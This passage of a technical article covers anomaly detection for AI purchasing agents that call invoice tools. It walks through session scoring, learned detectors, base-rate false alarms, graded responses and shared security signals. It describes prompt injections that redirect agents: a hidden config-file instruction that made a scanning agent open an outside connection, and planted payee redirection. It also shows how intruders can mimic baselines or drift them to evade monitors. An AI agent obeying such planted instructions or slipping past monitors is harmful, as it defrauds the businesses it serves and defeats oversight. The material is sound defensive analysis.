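In the last session, a thief redirects an invoice to their own account before approving it. The server has never recorded a call after `change_payee`, so each of the six possible next steps has a probability of 1/6, or 0.167. A threshold of 5 catches this session and passes every session in the log. Real logs are messier, so the company would set aside some honest sessions and choose a threshold that only, say, 1% of them exceed.

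Long sessions get higher anomaly scores just because they contain more steps. Dividing by the number of steps corrects this, but an impersonator can then hide one strange call among many ordinary ones. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, instead score a run by its single most unusual step. They were looking for agents that fail without an error message, not intruders. Their rule was best or tied for best on only 3 of their 13 datasets.

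The method also ignores the arguments of tool calls. A thief who submits a false invoice, then reads and approves it, gets a score of 0.3, the most normal result possible. The company can add a term to the score for whether the payee is new. If 3 of the 899 approvals paid a company for the first time, another first payment adds −ln(4/901), or 5.4. This puts the thief's session over the threshold, along with every session that makes an honest first payment to a new supplier.

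### Detectors that learn from examples

Learned detectors can use more of the information in a session than a table of counts can. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published test to the purchasing agent. In the test, a simulated procurement agent for a car manufacturer called its tools over MCP, and a gateway recorded the calls. The detector learns which tools normally follow which, and a language model summarizes the conditions under which each sequence makes sense. The detector flags a new session if the order is unfamiliar or the conditions don't hold.

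For this agent, the researchers produced 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions used unfamiliar sequences, and half used familiar ones in the wrong circumstances. With the language model GPT-OSS-120B, the system caught 93.3% of the abnormal sessions, compared with 49% for the same model without the learned rules. It also flagged about 6% of normal sessions, a rate calculated from its precision, recall and accuracy. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system caught 86.3% of the abnormal sessions and flagged about 1% of normal ones.

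Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on both normal and attacked sessions, so they detect attacks in general rather than departures from one client's usual behavior. The best-performing features came from a small language model that turns each call's arguments and response into numbers. One measure of performance was *AUROC*, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one, for which guessing gives 0.5. A neural network scored 0.64 with only tool names, response lengths and a code derived from the arguments, and 0.92 with the content of arguments and responses.

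Testing a detector on tasks it saw in training can also inflate its results. A detector without access to content scored 0.90 on tasks it had seen in training, but 0.64 on new ones. Zavrak attributes the difference to the detector memorizing which tools go with which task.

| Detector | Test data | Attacks or anomalies caught | Normal sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | Procurement agent | 93.3% | About 6% |
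| TraceAegis with Gemini 2.0 Flash | Procurement agent | 86.3% | About 1% |
| Zavrak's XGBoost detector | RAS-Eval: 605 normal sessions, 3,797 attacked | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| The same method | ATBench: 502 normal, 497 attacked | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) | 15 normal workflows, 15 malicious | 60% | 66.7% |

The detector in the last row flagged a database query followed by a PDF report and an email as data theft. Its training data consisted mostly of attacks, so it had learned to treat almost any series of steps as suspicious.

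*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes judging whole sessions by how far they have progressed through six stages of an attack. In one example, an attacker checks a bank balance, lists the payees, adds a new one and transfers money. Each call is permitted, but the series would raise an alarm. An honest customer paying a new supplier might make the same four calls. The design has no test results yet, because existing benchmarks lack labelled sessions in which harmless-looking calls build up to an attack.

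### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if impersonation is rare. *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that false alarms are the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. It compares the problem to a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

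Suppose the invoice server handles 10,000 sessions a day and one of them is an impersonation. The detector catches 95% of impersonations and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions:

true alarms per day = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms per day = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

That is about 105 false alarms for each true one, so an alarm has less than a 1% chance of being right. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate *F* would have to satisfy:

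9,999 × *F* = 0.95, so *F* ≈ 0.0095%

The detector could then flag at most one in about 10,500 honest sessions. None of the detectors in the table comes close to this. At the 7.1% false positive rate that Zavrak measured on RAS-Eval, the invoicing company would get about 710 false alarms a day.

Even showing that a detector is good enough takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.0095%, a company would need to run it on about 31,600 normal sessions without a false alarm. The procurement test had 1,300 normal sessions.

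The company can improve the odds that an alarm is real by running the detector only on sessions where theft is most likely. If 200 sessions a day involve paying a new supplier and the impersonated one is always among them, a 1% false-alarm rate gives two false alarms a day. The company can also require two warnings, such as an unusual payee and an unusual network address. If each check has the same rates as before and their errors are independent, requiring both wrongly flags about one honest session a day and catches 90% of impersonations. Their errors are seldom independent, because a customer that moves its agent to a new cloud may well change its workflow at the same time.

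### Different tasks and new models

A baseline is useful only if future behavior resembles past behavior, which is doubtful for AI agents. The purchasing agent in the example has never approved two invoices in one session. If the manager asks it to clear 20 at the end of the quarter, the step from one approval to the next invoice occurs 19 times. Each occurrence adds 6.8 to the score, for a total of about 130, so this legitimate session scores as far more abnormal than the theft.

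Keeping a separate baseline for each task helps, but the invoice server usually can't identify the agent's task. The normal behavior of a purchasing agent with a narrow job should still be much easier to learn than that of a general assistant that might do anything its user asks. TraceAegis's good results come from agents with fixed workflows, so they may not carry over to agents with more freedom.

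An update to the model or harness can abruptly change an agent's normal behavior. Naagarajan and Streif tested a mild version of this by making the agent choose its words more randomly. Their detector's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793, then recovered to 0.814 once they rebuilt the baseline from the changed agent's successful runs. They did not test a switch to another model, which could have a much larger effect.

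Rebuilding the baseline doesn't have to take long. In the same study, a few tens of successful runs were enough to set up the reference, and Naagarajan and Streif found only a small loss with as few as three. But their detector read the model's internal states, which the invoicing company can't do. The company also has to trust the sessions it learns from, because the behavior of an intruder already active during the rebuilding becomes part of the baseline. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by announcing updates in advance and confirming which of the new sessions were its own.

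### An intruder who stays within the baseline

An attacker who knows what behavior is normal can imitate it. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) introduced the term *mimicry attack* for an intrusion disguised as normal activity. Wagner and Soto studied software that monitored the requests programs made to the operating system, and used a mimicry attack to defeat a published detection system.

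Imitating an MCP client may be easier, because an attacker who has taken over the purchasing manager's machine can read the agent's logs and copy which tools it uses, when it works and the amounts it typically spends.

An intruder who moves slowly can also change what counts as normal. Many baselines give more weight to recent activity so that they can adapt to legitimate changes, but this means they adapt to the intruder's changes too. In a simulation in *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), an agent gradually changed its mix of tools. The detector's anomaly score rose to 0.39, then fell to 0.27 within 38 steps, although the agent had not gone back to its old behaviour. The baseline had adapted to the new mix. Keeping an older baseline for comparison would make this harder for an intruder, but it would also cause more false alarms after legitimate changes.

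The usual reply is that an attacker who stays within the baseline can do only limited damage. Suppose the purchasing agent approves at most five invoices a day, each for up to $8,000 and only to known suppliers. A thief who imitates it perfectly can only pay the manufacturer's real bills, and gains nothing by doing so. If the thief also controls one of the known suppliers, they can steal up to $40,000 a day, but they can't empty the account in an hour.

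This argument is good for payments but weaker for secrets, because at five invoices a day the thief can still read about 150 confidential invoices a month without looking unusual. The limit also applies only to what the baseline measures. If the baseline records the order of calls but not the payees, the thief can send every payment to themselves.

When the manufacturer can state a limit explicitly, a fixed rule is better than a learned one. A list of approved suppliers and a daily maximum still work against an intruder who knows them, don't drift, and don't cause alarms when the agent only changes the order of its work. Learned baselines are more useful for behaviour that nobody thought to write a rule about.

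### The genuine client with false instructions

Checking behaviour matters most when the caller really is the purchasing agent but is following a planted instruction to approve a second invoice from an unrelated company. The agent passes every identity check, so the invoice server can detect the problem only from what the agent tries to do.

Some evidence suggests that abnormal behavior by a known client can be detected. Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, the team hid instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository. After reading the file, the agent wrote its report before checking its findings and replaced a normal web address with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected both changes. Overall, it detected 132 of 140 altered sequences,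 or 94.3%.

However, the company's gateway recorded the agent's whole workflow, while the invoice server receives only the last part of a workflow. The server gets one call to read an invoice and one to approve it, in the usual order, and only the payee is wrong. Attacks like this, which change only the arguments, are the hardest to detect. In one of Zavrak's tests, a detector caught 87% of attacks that altered both the arguments and the responses, but only 37% of the 57 that altered arguments alone.

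Ordinary network monitoring is unlikely to help, because a redirected agent still sends the same kind of encrypted traffic to the same server. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, found that two common tools raised almost no alerts on simulated MCP traffic, but this is weak evidence because the tools also missed simulated malware.

The manufacturer is better placed to notice the attack because its systems hold the quote and the order for 500 pump seals, and no order matches the second invoice. A rule that every payment needs a matching order would stop this attack without any statistical analysis, unless the planted text also caused the agent to create the order.

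### Choosing a response

What a server should do about an alarm depends on what a mistake would cost. If a fraction *p* of alarms are true, a response is worthwhile when:

*p* × loss prevented > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

With 105 false alarms for each true one, the response has to prevent a loss more than 105 times as large as the cost of bothering an honest client. The costs below are assumptions for the purchasing agent:

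| Response | Effect on an honest client | Assumed cost | Worthwhile if it prevents a loss above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the session for later review | None | Almost nothing | Prevents no loss by itself |
| Ask the manager to confirm | A short wait | $2 | $210 |
| Allow reading but no payments | Payments wait for a review | $50 | $5,300 |
| Revoke all the agent's sessions | All work stops | $500 | $53,000 |

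An alarm that is wrong 99% of the time can still justify asking about a $1,000 invoice, but not shutting the agent down. If half the alarms were true, either response would be worthwhile when the loss exceeded the cost of that response.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a similar order. A person first reviews a suspicious agent while it keeps running, and the system isolates the agent only if the deviation is very large or persists.

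Logging preserves evidence, but the money may be gone before anyone reads the logs. Microsoft's agent detections all run offline, after the activity, and Zavrak's detector needs the complete session. An invoicing company that relies on such methods could hold first payments to a new supplier for a day to give a slow detector time to work.

Fresh authentication stops a thief who has only a copied access token, but it doesn't stop a genuine agent that is following planted instructions. In that case, the manager has to see the payee and amount and approve the payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the authorization server obtain this approval, for example through a notification on the manager's phone. They don't accept a click in the agent's own window as sufficient authorization, which is sensible because an attacker who controls the harness could fake the click. They note, though,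 that the existing standard for such notifications doesn't fit approvals in the middle of a task very well. An agent that works at night would also have to wait until morning for approval.

Narrower permissions let the agent continue with harmless work, such as reading invoices and preparing payments, while someone checks the suspicious payment. This is often the best compromise for a business that can tolerate late payments but not a halt in purchasing.

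Revocation makes sense when there is stronger evidence than an unusual session, for example when the same token is in use from two countries at once. But Microsoft warns that its detector for unusual tokens, which looks at location and similar signs, has a higher than normal chance of false alarms, so even this evidence needs care.

### Sharing the alarm with other services

If the invoice server detects a thief, that thief may also be using the manufacturer's bank and parts catalogue. *Shared security signals* are standard messages that one service can use to warn others. The OpenID Foundation has approved three specifications for them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*. The most relevant here is *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), which is designed for "human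 or robotic users".

The invoice server might send this message to the manufacturer's identity system:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://invoices.example.com",
  "jti": "7c1f0b6e52",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "aud": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque", "id": "purchasing-agent-17" },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/risk-level-change": {
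      "principal": "SESSION",
      "previous_level": "LOW",
      "current_level": "HIGH",
      "risk_reason": "UNFAMILIAR_PAYEE"
    }
  }
}
```

CAEP also has messages for changes in a token's contents, changes in how strongly the user has authenticated, and revoked sessions. These messages match the graded responses fairly well. After a high-risk warning, the manufacturer could investigate and then send a "session revoked" message to every service the agent uses. Microsoft's system does something similar within one company. When an administrator confirms that an agent is compromised, this sets the agent's risk to high, and Microsoft offers an access policy that then blocks it.

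A server that verifies tokens itself can also use these messages to reject a revoked token at once instead of waiting for it to expire. Kasselman and colleagues require services that receive such a message to stop using tokens or earlier decisions that are no longer valid.

A false alarm can spread just as quickly. If every service revokes access as soon as one of them reports a high risk, a single mistaken detector can stop the purchasing agent everywhere, and an attacker who controls one service can do so on purpose. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale describe messages passing between cooperating services, so companies have to decide in advance whose warnings to trust. The bank could respond to the invoice server's warning by asking the manager to confirm the next payment, and revoke access only if the message comes from the manufacturer.
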